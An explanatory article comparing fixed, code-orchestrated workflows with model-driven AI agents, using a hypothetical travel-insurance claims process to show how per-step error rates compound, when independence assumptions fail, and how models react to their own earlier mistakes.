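# Fixed workflows versus AI agents: how failures compound across many steps

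## What fixed workflows and agents are

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies now use such models for work that takes many steps, from translating old software to handling customer refunds. In a *fixed workflow*, programmers decide the order of the steps in advance and write it into ordinary code. In an *agent*, the model picks each next step as the work proceeds. People who favour fixed workflows often argue that a small chance of error at each step becomes a large chance of an error somewhere when there are many steps. How much a fixed workflow reduces that chance depends on what its programmers have fixed. Such workflows are usually called "deterministic", but the word has at least three meanings.

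### Models, tool calls and orchestration

A model works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A further piece of software, the decoder, picks one token and appends it, and the calculation starts again on a text one token longer. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the formula:

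$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. In their toy case, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 64% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. The decoder usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers. At a temperature of zero, it normally takes the top token.

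A language model only produces text. To let it act, a programmer gives it a list of *tools*, which are functions it may request, such as looking up an order, sending an email or running a database query. The model requests one by writing a *tool call*, a short structured text with the tool's name and its inputs. The surrounding program reads the call, runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-service system looks up order A173 on one run and escalates the case to a human on another. The two calls differ by a few tokens but have different effects on the business.

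Model calls need *orchestration*, which means deciding which step runs next, what input it gets, and when the work stops.

### Who decides the next step

The distinction between workflows and agents goes back at least to December 2024, when Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. They define workflows as systems that run models and tools "through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". In an agent, a model uses tools in a loop, and the result of each action feeds into the next choice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists typical conditions for ending the loop, such as a reply that requests no tool or a maximum number of turns. The guide likewise does not count an application as an agent if it contains a model but does not let the model control execution.

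In a fixed workflow, ordinary code controls the order of the steps, even if some of them call a model, whereas in an agent the model itself chooses the next step. Not everyone uses the terms this way. OpenAI uses "workflow" for the task that an agent carries out. Simon Willison, in a note also titled *Building effective agents*, complained that people who use the word "agent" tend to assume everyone else shares their definition.

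Lwin and Kumar (2026) use a stricter definition in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, an experiment on translating programs out of an old business language. They call orchestration deterministic if the same inputs, configuration and system state always give the same sequence of tool calls. The model writes the translated code but does not select tools, start retries or end the run. In the version they compare it with, the model also does those three things.

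The system that Lwin and Kumar built chooses its next step based on facts such as whether any file has changed, and when one way of applying an edit fails, it tries the next on a fixed list. If the model writes a slightly different edit on a second run, it can therefore set off a different fallback. Two runs with the same "system state" are sure to produce matching *traces* (the records of what each step received, did and returned) only if that state includes whatever the model has just written. On that reading, the code guarantees that the same situation always leads to the same next step, but not that every run of the same case follows the same list of steps.

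### One insurance claim, handled both ways

A hypothetical insurer settles small travel claims by email in ten steps. A model does five of the steps, and ordinary code does the other five. The process and all its figures are also hypothetical.

| Step | Work | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the email; extract name, policy number, date and amount | Model |
| 2 | Look up the policy in the database | Code |
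| 3 | Label the type of claim | Model |
| 4 | Check that the policy covered the date of the event | Code |
| 5 | Read the attached receipts; extract dates and amounts | Model |
| 6 | Convert currencies and add up the amounts | Code |
| 7 | Judge whether the policy's wording covers the event | Model |
| 8 | Apply the deductible and the limit | Code |
| 9 | Write the letter to the customer | Model |
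| 10 | Issue the payment and record it | Code |

A suitcase arrives two days late. Its owner buys clothes for 180 euros and sends photographs of the receipts to the insurer. The policy has a deductible of 50 euros, so the insurer should pay 130 euros.

As a fixed workflow, the process is a short program. It sends the email to the model with an instruction to return four fields, then uses the policy number from the answer to query the database. Next, it sends the model the email again with a list of permitted claim types. It continues through the remaining steps and stops after step 10. The model's output at step 3 cannot make the program skip step 4. If the policy has lapsed, or the model finds no policy number, the program follows a branch that somebody wrote beforehand, probably one that puts the claim in a clerk's queue.

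The agent keeps the same model and the same five functions. The database lookup, date check, currency sum, payment formula and bank transfer become tools, along with a few others for opening attachments and sending email. The model receives the claims manual as its instructions. It reads the email and writes a tool call, the program runs it, and the loop continues until the model writes a reply without a tool call. On an ordinary claim, the agent may well follow the ten steps in the usual order. It may also open the receipts first, write to the airline for proof of the delay, or pay without checking the dates because the email mentioned a valid policy.

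The arithmetic is as exact as before because the same function does it, but there is no longer a guarantee that the function will run at all, or that it will run at the right moment and on the right numbers. In exchange, the agent has some way to handle an email that claims for two travellers on two policies, which the ten-step program wasn't built to handle.

OpenAI lists processing a home insurance claim among the jobs that suit an agent, because much of the information is in free text and documents. In guidance for its watsonx Orchestrate product, IBM recommends deterministic steps for compliance checks and financial transactions, which a claim also involves.

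### Three meanings of "deterministic"

When an engineer calls the first version of the claims process deterministic, they mean that its control flow is fixed. A manager may take this to mean that the same email will always produce the same result, or even that the result will be right. Writing the orchestration in code guarantees only the fixed control flow. Lwin and Kumar say that their system confines randomness to the code that the model writes, but does not remove it. In the claims workflow, all ten steps run in the same order on Monday and Tuesday, yet the model may label the suitcase "delayed baggage" on Monday and, wrongly, "lost baggage" on Tuesday.

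Repeatable output depends on the model and the machines that run it, and setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee it. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

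The cause is rounding. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they go. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference like this is enough to put the other one first, and every later token then builds on a different text. After a switch to routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. But a test job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

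Most customers who rent a model over the internet do not have that option. *GYROval* (2026) reports that hosted services do not guarantee identical output, and cites Anthropic's documentation, according to which results will vary somewhat even at temperature zero. Batching is not the only cause. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes measurements on requests sent one at a time, where reusing stored calculations still changes how much of a request the server computes in one pass, which sometimes changes the answer. The temperature setting is also being phased out. According to OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it.

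An agent's output can also vary because its tools return live data. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random numbers cannot keep a database row or a web page unchanged. Still, if an engineer records every tool result and replays it on a server with the repaired arithmetic, the agent should make the same calls every time. If those calls leave out the date check, the agent pays out on a lapsed policy in every run. Its output is then repeatable, even though the payment is wrong and nobody fixed the control flow in advance.

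Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) build this separation into a measure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task five times and score the consistency of the outcome as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed, then average the scores over tasks. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

A system can also be correct without being consistent. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct answers to where Feynman was born. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek's R1 model received the same reasoning problem twice and reached the same correct value by derivations that differed token by token. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action across runs far more reliably than they kept to the same order. A claims agent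 might pay 130 euros every time, but open the receipts first on one run, look up the policy first on the next, and word the letter differently each time. The traveller will not care, but an auditor may, because changes in the order make it harder to verify that every claim went through the required checks.

### Designs between the two poles

Many systems mix the two designs. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes an industry shift from open-ended conversations between agents towards explicit graphs, in which the developer sets the permitted transitions and the model makes local decisions. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) sorts such systems by when their structure becomes final (before deployment, at the start of a run, or during it) and by how much it can change while the system is in use. Some systems keep a fixed structure,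 while others can select among existing parts, generate a new structure, or edit the structure during a run.

In the most fixed systems, the model only carries out steps that a programmer has laid out. The ten-step claims program works this way, as does what Anthropic calls prompt chaining, where each model call works on the previous call's output and code can check the result in between. A system with branches is still fixed if a programmer wrote them; Yue and colleagues count "if retrieval fails, retry once" as static.

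The model can also pick the branch. Anthropic calls this routing, where a model sorts incoming cases into categories and code sends each category down its own path. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that prompts the model to name the next stage and passes the answer through a coded switch. Step 3 of the claims process could do this, with one path for baggage and another for medical bills. The model might choose the wrong path, but it can only choose among paths already in the code. Anthropic classes routing as a workflow. Routing fails Lwin and Kumar's strict test because the model's label affects which tools run, but it is still a fixed workflow when judged by where the orchestration is written.

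A workflow can allow more freedom by confining an agent to one stage. Qi and colleagues run open-ended jobs as a loop in which the program sets the maximum number of rounds and the stopping checks, while the model chooses each action. At step 5, such an agent could spend up to eight rounds enlarging a blurred photograph, opening a second attachment and trying again, then return dates and amounts in a fixed format. It has no payment tool, so the worst it can do is return wrong figures. IBM recommends this nesting for steps that need interpretation. By default, its product also does the reverse, with an agent that reads the customer's message and calls the whole coded workflow as a single tool. The agent can't change the steps inside the workflow, but it does write the inputs, and IBM warns that it may rephrase them from one identical request to the next.

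Labels are unreliable for systems that fall between fixed workflows and agents. Anthropic classes a pattern called orchestrator-workers as a workflow. A central model breaks the task into subtasks, hands them to other model calls and combines the results. Judged by who decides the steps, this pattern is closer to an agent, because the model, not a programmer, chooses the subtasks.

A model can also write the orchestration once and take no further part in it. In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a model turn a written specification into functions of 20 to 50 lines inside templates that engineers have already tested. The code must pass a security scan, syntax and type checks, a trial run in a sealed environment and a comparison with known correct answers. It then runs as ordinary software. Where a step needs reading comprehension, as with a badly scanned invoice, the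 code calls a model for that task only, in a format fixed beforehand. Trooskens and colleagues aim for no variation in the orchestration across 1,000 identical inputs, but accept that the model calls inside the steps will vary.

Because the model writes the program only once, the insurer's staff could test a generated claims program on last year's files before using it to pay anyone, and every new claim would then go through the steps they had tested. A model could instead write a new plan for each email and have code carry it out. The execution would be just as exact, but nobody would have tested the plan, and Qi and colleagues observe that code executes a wrong or incomplete plan as exactly as a correct one.

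## Why the chances of failure multiply, and what that assumes

Suppose each of the ten steps in the claims process goes right 95% of the time. (The other rates for the claims process below are also assumptions.) Out of 1,000 claims, 950 come through step 1 without a mistake. Step 2 handles 95% of those correctly, which leaves about 902, and step 3 leaves about 857. By the end of step 10, about 599 claims contain no mistake and the other 401 contain at least one.

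### The product rule

The *step success rate* is the chance that a step goes right, given that all earlier steps did. According to the *product rule*, the chance that every step goes right is the product of these rates:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

If every step has the same success rate $p$, the product over $n$ steps is $p^n$. At 95% per step, 10 steps all succeed 59.9% of the time, and 20 steps all succeed 35.8% of the time. At 99%, 20 steps all succeed 81.8% of the time.

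In this form the rule is true, because each rate already takes the earlier steps into account. The assumptions come from how people estimate the rates. An engineer who wants a rate for step 7, which judges whether the policy covers the event, will probably test it on a sample of ordinary claims. But the rate in the formula is for claims that have already passed six steps without a mistake. Those claims are likely to be tidier, with legible receipts and a simple story, so the two rates can differ. Multiplying rates from separate tests is safe only if failures at different steps are *independent*, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at the others.

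### Lusser's law

Engineers call the product rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on Germany's V-1 flying bomb in the Second World War. Accounts of its origin differ. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, write that the first ten V-1s all blew up on the launching pad or came down too soon, even though the builders had tried to use high-quality parts. They say Lusser derived the law when the builders called him in as a consultant. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Robert Lusser Collection* lists him as a designer of the V-1 and dates the law to his work on American rockets after 1953.

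Lusser's law applies to a system that works only if all its components work. *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015) explains that the law surprised people because an unmanned missile has many more such components than a piloted aircraft, so each one has to be far more reliable. Lusser later predicted from his calculations that the Apollo programme would fail to reach the Moon.

Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969. Jones (2018), in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, blames the wrong forecasts on overly cautious failure rates for the components, not on the multiplication. If 1,000 parts must all work, a reliability of 99.9% each gives the whole system a 37% chance of working, while 99.99% gives it 90%. Slightly underestimating the reliability of each part can therefore make the estimate for the whole rocket far too low. NASA responded to the wrong forecasts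 by abandoning such calculations. Jones argues that this decision led to an unnecessarily risky design for the Space Shuttle, and calls it the ultimate cause of the Shuttle disasters.

### LeCun's argument about language models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the same multiplication to tokens at New York University's debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). In his argument, every possible text is a path through a branching tree, and the correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability $e$ of taking the text out of the smaller tree. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. Training can lower $e$, but LeCun held that it could not remove the decline. On a slide for his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024),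 he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

LeCun has since been more explicit about the assumptions. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. By September 2025, he had added the words "assuming independence of errors" to the slide, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. His conclusion has changed little. He has left Meta to build a different kind of AI, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he still says language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

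The argument may have a weaker point than its assumption of independence, because $e$ can mean two things. Suppose a model writes that the deductible is 60 euros, and two lines later corrects this to 50. If a correct answer may contain a slip that is later corrected, the text never left the tree, so $e$ counts only the errors that stay in the final answer and may be tiny. If every false statement counts as leaving the tree, $e$ is larger, but the text can return to it. The argument needs a single definition under which $e$ is fairly large and leaving the tree is permanent.

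Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but disputes whether it describes the systems people use. At an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a fully correct text falls to half after about 70 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. At 0.1%, it falls to half after about 700. Models routinely write correct texts much longer than 70 tokens, so they can't be making unrecoverable errors at a fixed rate of 1% per token.

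*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) starts from the same mismatch and suggests that only a few tokens carry much risk. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key ones, the chance of a correct text becomes

$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for key tokens and for all others. Take an answer of 1,000 tokens, with 20 key tokens that each go wrong 1% of the time and 980 others that go wrong 0.001% of the time. (These figures are only for illustration.) The answer is correct 81% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had an error rate of 1%, it would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. The new formula is still a product, however. If an answer twice as long has twice as many key tokens, the chance of success still falls exponentially, only more slowly.

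### The premises, one by one

As a case for fixed workflows over agents, the argument needs five premises:

1. Every step is needed, so that one wrong step spoils the result.
2. Failures at different steps are independent.
3. The success rate is constant from the first step to the last.
4. Nobody and nothing repairs an error.
5. The workflow and the agent go through the same steps.

Some steps can go wrong without doing harm. If the model labels the late suitcase "lost baggage" instead of "delayed baggage", and the policy treats both alike, the traveller still gets 130 euros. But some evidence suggests that long tasks mostly depend on every part. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' success rate on a set of research-engineering tasks fell with task length roughly as it would if each task were a chain of subtasks that all had to succeed.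 This evidence is indirect, since Ord inferred the chain from the shape of the curve and did not look at the subtasks.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence against a constant success rate. As models worked through a long series of equally simple steps, their accuracy per step fell. When that happens, $p^n$ with the early value of $p$ overestimates the chance that all $n$ steps succeed. One possible reason for the fall is that a model builds on its own earlier errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls this by its established name, exposure bias, and *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a formula for it but does not fit the formula to data.

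Recovery from errors changes the shape of the success curve as well as its steepness. LeCun's slide cites *Faith and Fate* (2023), which contains a proof that allows for recovery. If a correct state goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and a wrong one is corrected with probability at most $c$, then over a long task the chance of being correct tends to at most $c/(c+\epsilon)$. With no recovery, this limit is zero, as in LeCun's formula. With a 5% chance of error and a 20% chance of recovery at each step, the chance of being correct approaches 80% as the task gets longer. Ord reads the agent data as a hint that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes.

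### What happens when errors overlap

If errors are linked rather than independent, the true figure can be better than the product, although people often assume it must be worse. If each of the ten steps goes wrong on exactly 50 of the 1,000 claims, the number of claims that come out right depends on whether these are the same 50 each time.

They might be. Perhaps 50 customers sent unreadable scans, and all ten steps fail on those claims and no others. Then 950 claims come out right, or 95%. At the other extreme, every step fails on a different 50 claims. Then 500 claims contain one mistake each, and only 50% come out right. The result cannot fall outside this range. The whole process can't succeed more often than its least reliable step, and ten steps with 50 failures each can't spoil more than 500 claims. In general,

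$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i) \;\le\; P(\text{all right}) \;\le\; \min_i\, p_i$$

where $p_i$ is now the success rate of step $i$ over all claims. (If the sum is greater than 1, the lower limit is zero.)

If failures are independent, 59.9% of the insurer's claims come out right, which is much closer to the bottom of the range than to the top. Linked errors can therefore lower that share by at most ten percentage points, but can raise it by up to 35. The share rises when errors cluster in the same claims, because a second error in a claim that is already wrong doesn't add another wrong claim.

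We would also expect failures to cluster when some cases are harder than others. Suppose 90% of claims are easy and succeed 99% of the time at each step, while the other 10% are hard and succeed 59% of the time. The average per step is still 95%, but even if failures are independent within each group, the process now gets 81% of claims right instead of 60%. Out of 1,000 claims, nearly all of the 100 hard ones fail, compared with about 40 at a uniform 95% per step, but only about 86 of the 900 easy ones fail, compared with about 361. Ord similarly points out that the combined success rate for tasks of mixed difficulty falls more slowly than an exponential curve.

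Linked errors can also lower the chance that every step succeeds. A short email may make it easy to extract the four fields but give too little detail to judge whether the policy covers the event. A long email may give enough detail but make the fields harder to extract. Steps 1 and 7 would then tend to fail on different claims, so multiplying the steps' success rates would slightly overstate the workflow's overall success rate.

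Overlapping failures are the best case for a chain in which every step must succeed. People probably believe that dependence always hurts because it does hurt backup systems. An aircraft that can fly on either of two engines is in danger only if both fail. If each engine fails on 5% of flights (an unrealistically high figure, for illustration), independent failures coincide on 0.25% of flights, but if both engines share a faulty fuel line, they may coincide on 5%. Overlapping failures are also the worst case when a second model checks the first and shares its blind spots.

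One kind of dependence between steps is causal, as when a wrong policy number at step 1 leads to wrong answers later. In a two-step example, the first step succeeds 95% of the time, and the second succeeds 95% of the time after a success but only 50% of the time after a failure. Both succeed in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases. The 50% doesn't affect this result because it applies only to cases that have already failed. But someone who measures the second step over all cases will find an average success rate of 92.75%, multiply it by 95%, and get 88.1%, which is too low. Errors that cause other errors do make failed cases worse, though, because a claim with six mistakes is harder to correct than a claim with one.

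### How many steps a system can reach

The product rule also gives the number of steps that a system can take before its chance of success drops to some chosen level $s$. Setting $p^n = s$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% per step, the chance of success reaches 50% after about 69 steps. At 99.9% it takes about 693.

| Success rate per step | Steps until 50% | Steps until 90% | Steps until 99% |
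|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13.5 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 69 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues derive this formula from the same assumptions as LeCun, but they use it to argue for optimism. A model needs a success rate of 91.7% per step to have an even chance of completing eight steps. It needs 95.8% for 16 steps, 97.9% for 32 and 98.9% for 64. Each doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in accuracy, from about four percentage points to two and then one. Progress would therefore appear to be slowing on a chart of accuracy per step, even as the length of task the model can complete kept doubling.

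So the formula is consistent with both views. A sceptic holds $p$ fixed and lets $n$ grow, while an optimist holds $s$ fixed and lets $p$ improve. One company could buy an agent because it believes errors compound, and another could refuse one for the same reason, with both doing the arithmetic correctly. They would disagree about $p$ and how fast it is rising.

The table also shows that if the insurer wants 99% of its claims to be right after ten steps, every step has to succeed 99.9% of the time. Testing whether a step is that reliable is hard. A step with a true success rate of 99% will get through a test of 100 cases without a single failure 37% of the time, so the insurer could easily mistake it for one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the insurer made that mistake about all ten steps, only about 90% of its claims would be right, instead of 99%.

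### What counts as a step

These figures depend on what counts as a step, and there is no natural unit. The claims process has ten steps because its designer divided it that way. Someone else might merge steps, such as reading the email and reading the receipts, to get five broad stages, or might count each extracted field and each currency conversion separately to get 50. At 95% per step, the chance that the whole claim is right would be 77.4% with five steps, 59.9% with ten and 7.7% with 50, though the work is the same in all three cases.

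It is a mistake to keep the same per-step success rate when dividing the same task into a different number of steps. If a step that succeeds 95% of the time is split into two equal halves, each half must succeed about 97.5% of the time, since 0.975 × 0.975 is roughly 0.95. A per-step rate therefore applies only to the division of the task for which it was measured. The popular version of the argument assumes a 95% success rate and 20 steps, usually without a measurement of either.

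Moving between tokens and steps makes the problem worse. Step 9 writes a letter of perhaps 250 tokens. If the letter is right 95% of the time, the error rate per token is about 0.02%. If the error rate were 1% per token, the unit LeCun uses in his illustration, the letter would be right only 8% of the time, so a rate that is rather good for a step is far too high for a token.

Ord avoids this problem by measuring a task in minutes of skilled human work. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, the predicted chance of success for an hour's work is the same whether it is described as one task, as six ten-minute tasks, or as one 20-minute task and 40 one-minute tasks. This works only if a minute of one kind of work is about as risky for the model as a minute of another. In the claims process, a clerk might spend as long adding up receipts as judging the wording of the policy, but the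 two are probably not equally risky for the model.

A designer can't make a process more reliable just by dividing it into fewer steps. Putting steps 1 and 3 into a single request to the model removes a factor from the formula, but the model still has to find the policy number and label the claim. Combining them may make the process more or less reliable, and the designer can only find out by testing the combined step.

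### What five coded steps remove

Ordinary code does five of the ten steps in the claims process, and a model does the other five. If the model did all ten, with a 95% success rate on each, 59.9% of claims would come out right. If the code never makes a mistake, only the model's five steps can fail, and the share of claims that come out right is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77.4%.

This is a large gain, but almost a quarter of claims still go wrong in a workflow that an engineer would call deterministic. Fixing the order of the steps doesn't stop the model's errors from compounding. If the model misreads the policy number, correctly working code will look up the wrong customer's policy. To get 99% of claims right, even with perfect code, each of the five model steps would need to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

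The code and the specification the programmer worked from also have to be right. Jones recounts that NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a mix-up between English and metric units in the navigation system. A claims program can contain a similar fault. Suppose a policy has a deductible of 50 euros and a limit of 500, and a customer loses 600 euros. If the policy subtracts the deductible before applying the limit, the customer is owed 500 euros, but a program that applies the limit first pays only 450. Both orders give 130 euros for the late suitcase, so a test on small claims would not reveal the fault.

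An average success rate describes such a fault badly, because the program pays the wrong amount on every claim above 500 euros and on none below, rather than failing at random on 5% of claims. This makes the fault easier to find and fix once somebody tests a claim above 500 euros, but more expensive if nobody does.

The step from 59.9% to 77.4% shows the effect of having code do the arithmetic instead of the model, not the effect of replacing an agent with a fixed workflow. The claims agent has the same five functions as tools, so its arithmetic can be just as exact, but it must also choose which function to call, when, and with what inputs. If it makes ten such choices, the chance of a correct claim falls from 77.4% to 76.6% when each choice is right 99.9% of the time, to 70.0% at 99%, and to 46.3% at 95%. In the 99.9% case, the fixed order gains the insurer less than one percentage point.

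Even that calculation assumes that the agent goes through the same ten steps. It may skip labelling the claim when the type is obvious, which leaves four model steps and raises their joint success rate to 81.5%. But it may also open the same receipt three times or write to the airline unnecessarily, and each extra step is another chance to fail. Anyone can count the steps in a fixed workflow by reading the code, but counting an agent's steps requires running it and looking at the traces.

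## Whether an early mistake makes later ones more likely

The calculations so far assumed that each of the model's steps in the claims process had a 95% success rate, however late it came. A model might do worse at later steps, either because it has more text to read or because that text includes the model's earlier mistakes. Researchers can separate these two causes by editing the text. Only the first can lower the chance that every step goes right, because the second applies only after a step has gone wrong.

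### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues used a task in which every step is easy. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the word determined the next step and the dictionary stayed in the input, the model did not need to plan or use any knowledge of its own. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. Most errors came from having to keep track of the total as well.

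Five of the seven models in the main test got the first turn right nearly every time. But the best of them, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its runs, so its average success rate per turn was at most about 95.5%.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn on its own. If the total was already 10 too high and the model added the next number correctly, the turn counted as right, so an error carried forward counted only once. Accuracy on this measure still fell as the task went on.

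To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than at turn 1 because the text was longer. It fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect called *self-conditioning*. Models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a text with many wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

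Larger models overcame only the effect of length. When every earlier answer in the history was correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect at turn 100. But they too did worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, resisted self-conditioning. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. This may be because their working did not refer back to those answers. Telling other models to think step by step did not remove the effect. Telling models to recheck the last total helped some of them for a while, but the extra working soon filled their context windows.

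In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model all the words in one message and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. In 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six words without writing out their working. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000. But this test had no earlier turns, so it does not show how either model would react to its own mistakes.

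### What happens after the first mistake

The *hazard rate* is the chance that a task fails at a given step if no earlier step has failed. Each step success rate in the product rule is one minus the hazard rate at that step, so it applies only to runs with no earlier failure. Self-conditioning, in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, therefore cannot lower the chance of a perfect run, but that chance can fall if the success rate declines even without earlier mistakes.

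Here are three versions of the ten-step claims process, again with invented rates. In the first, every step succeeds 95% of the time. In the second, steps succeed 95% of the time until the first mistake and 60% after it. In the third, mistakes don't affect later steps, but the success rate drops by half a percentage point per step, from 95% at step 1 to 90.5% at step 10.

| Version | Claims with no mistake | Mistakes per faulty claim | Success rate at step 10, over all claims |
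|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 59.9% | 1.2 | 95% |
| Worse after a mistake | 59.9% | 3.0 | 82% |
| Worse with each step | 47.1% | 1.4 | 90.5% |

The second version gets 128 more claims in every 1,000 completely right than the third, even though it has the lowest success rate at step 10. Comparing the versions on that step alone would therefore rank their reliability incorrectly.

Self-conditioning does matter when the first mistake is harmless, as with the suitcase labelled "lost baggage", because it could still make a costly mistake at step 7 more likely. It also matters when someone has to correct the result, because a clerk would find three mistakes in a typical faulty claim instead of one.

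If the process can correct itself, self-conditioning may also make recovery less likely. With a 5% chance of error at each step, cutting the chance of recovery from 20% to 10% lowers the long-run chance of being correct from 80% to 67%.

Agents can fail to correct a mistake even when evidence of it is available. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full traces of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The mistake that caused the failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes successful runs, including any in which an agent noticed and fixed a mistake, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

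Mistakes also cluster in finished documents. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) checked 77,272 statements in 1,440 memos by AI agents against official filings. The filings contradicted 1.2% to 1.8% of the statements, depending on the agent, and 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted statement. If errors were independent, roughly 47% to 62% of memos would have contained one, given an average of 54 statements per memo. One error may have led to another, or some companies may have been harder to write about, and the counts are consistent with both explanations.

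### Wrong text in the history of other models

Outside the running-sum task, self-conditioning is hard to distinguish from task difficulty, because a hard task produces both more errors and more failures. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, but they had to judge this from descriptions of what went wrong.

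Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran a more controlled test. They paused a small Qwen3 model partway through tasks in a simulated household and inserted failed actions that had changed nothing there. Three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, but neutral text of the same length lowered it by nearly 6. Across all the comparisons, errors lowered the success rate by only 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. In ordinary runs, the same model succeeded 40% of the time when it made no errors and 8% when it made some. Much of that gap probably comes from harder tasks, although an ordinary run can also contain more than three failed actions.

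Earlier mistakes can mislead even reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check these before writing their own. On competition mathematics, the accuracy of most of the open models fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, and some lost far more. With one wrong solution, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on one set of problems. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on that set, but fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on another. These sets had only 10 and 13 problems, so the smaller differences are uncertain. On a number puzzle, the models' new solutions resembled the wrong ones in structure. Telling the models that the earlier solution was wrong did not eliminate the effect.

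Reasoning may help most when a model can start afresh. In the running-sum task, all the words are still in the conversation, so a model can add them up again without looking at its old totals, but a model that has to check a wrong solution cannot ignore it. Starting afresh also did better in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which compares models with and without the earlier conversation. In 34 combinations of model and task, only the fresh start succeeded, and in five only the version with the history did. The history does not do equal harm throughout, however. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), editing a model's past replies changed later results only at some positions.

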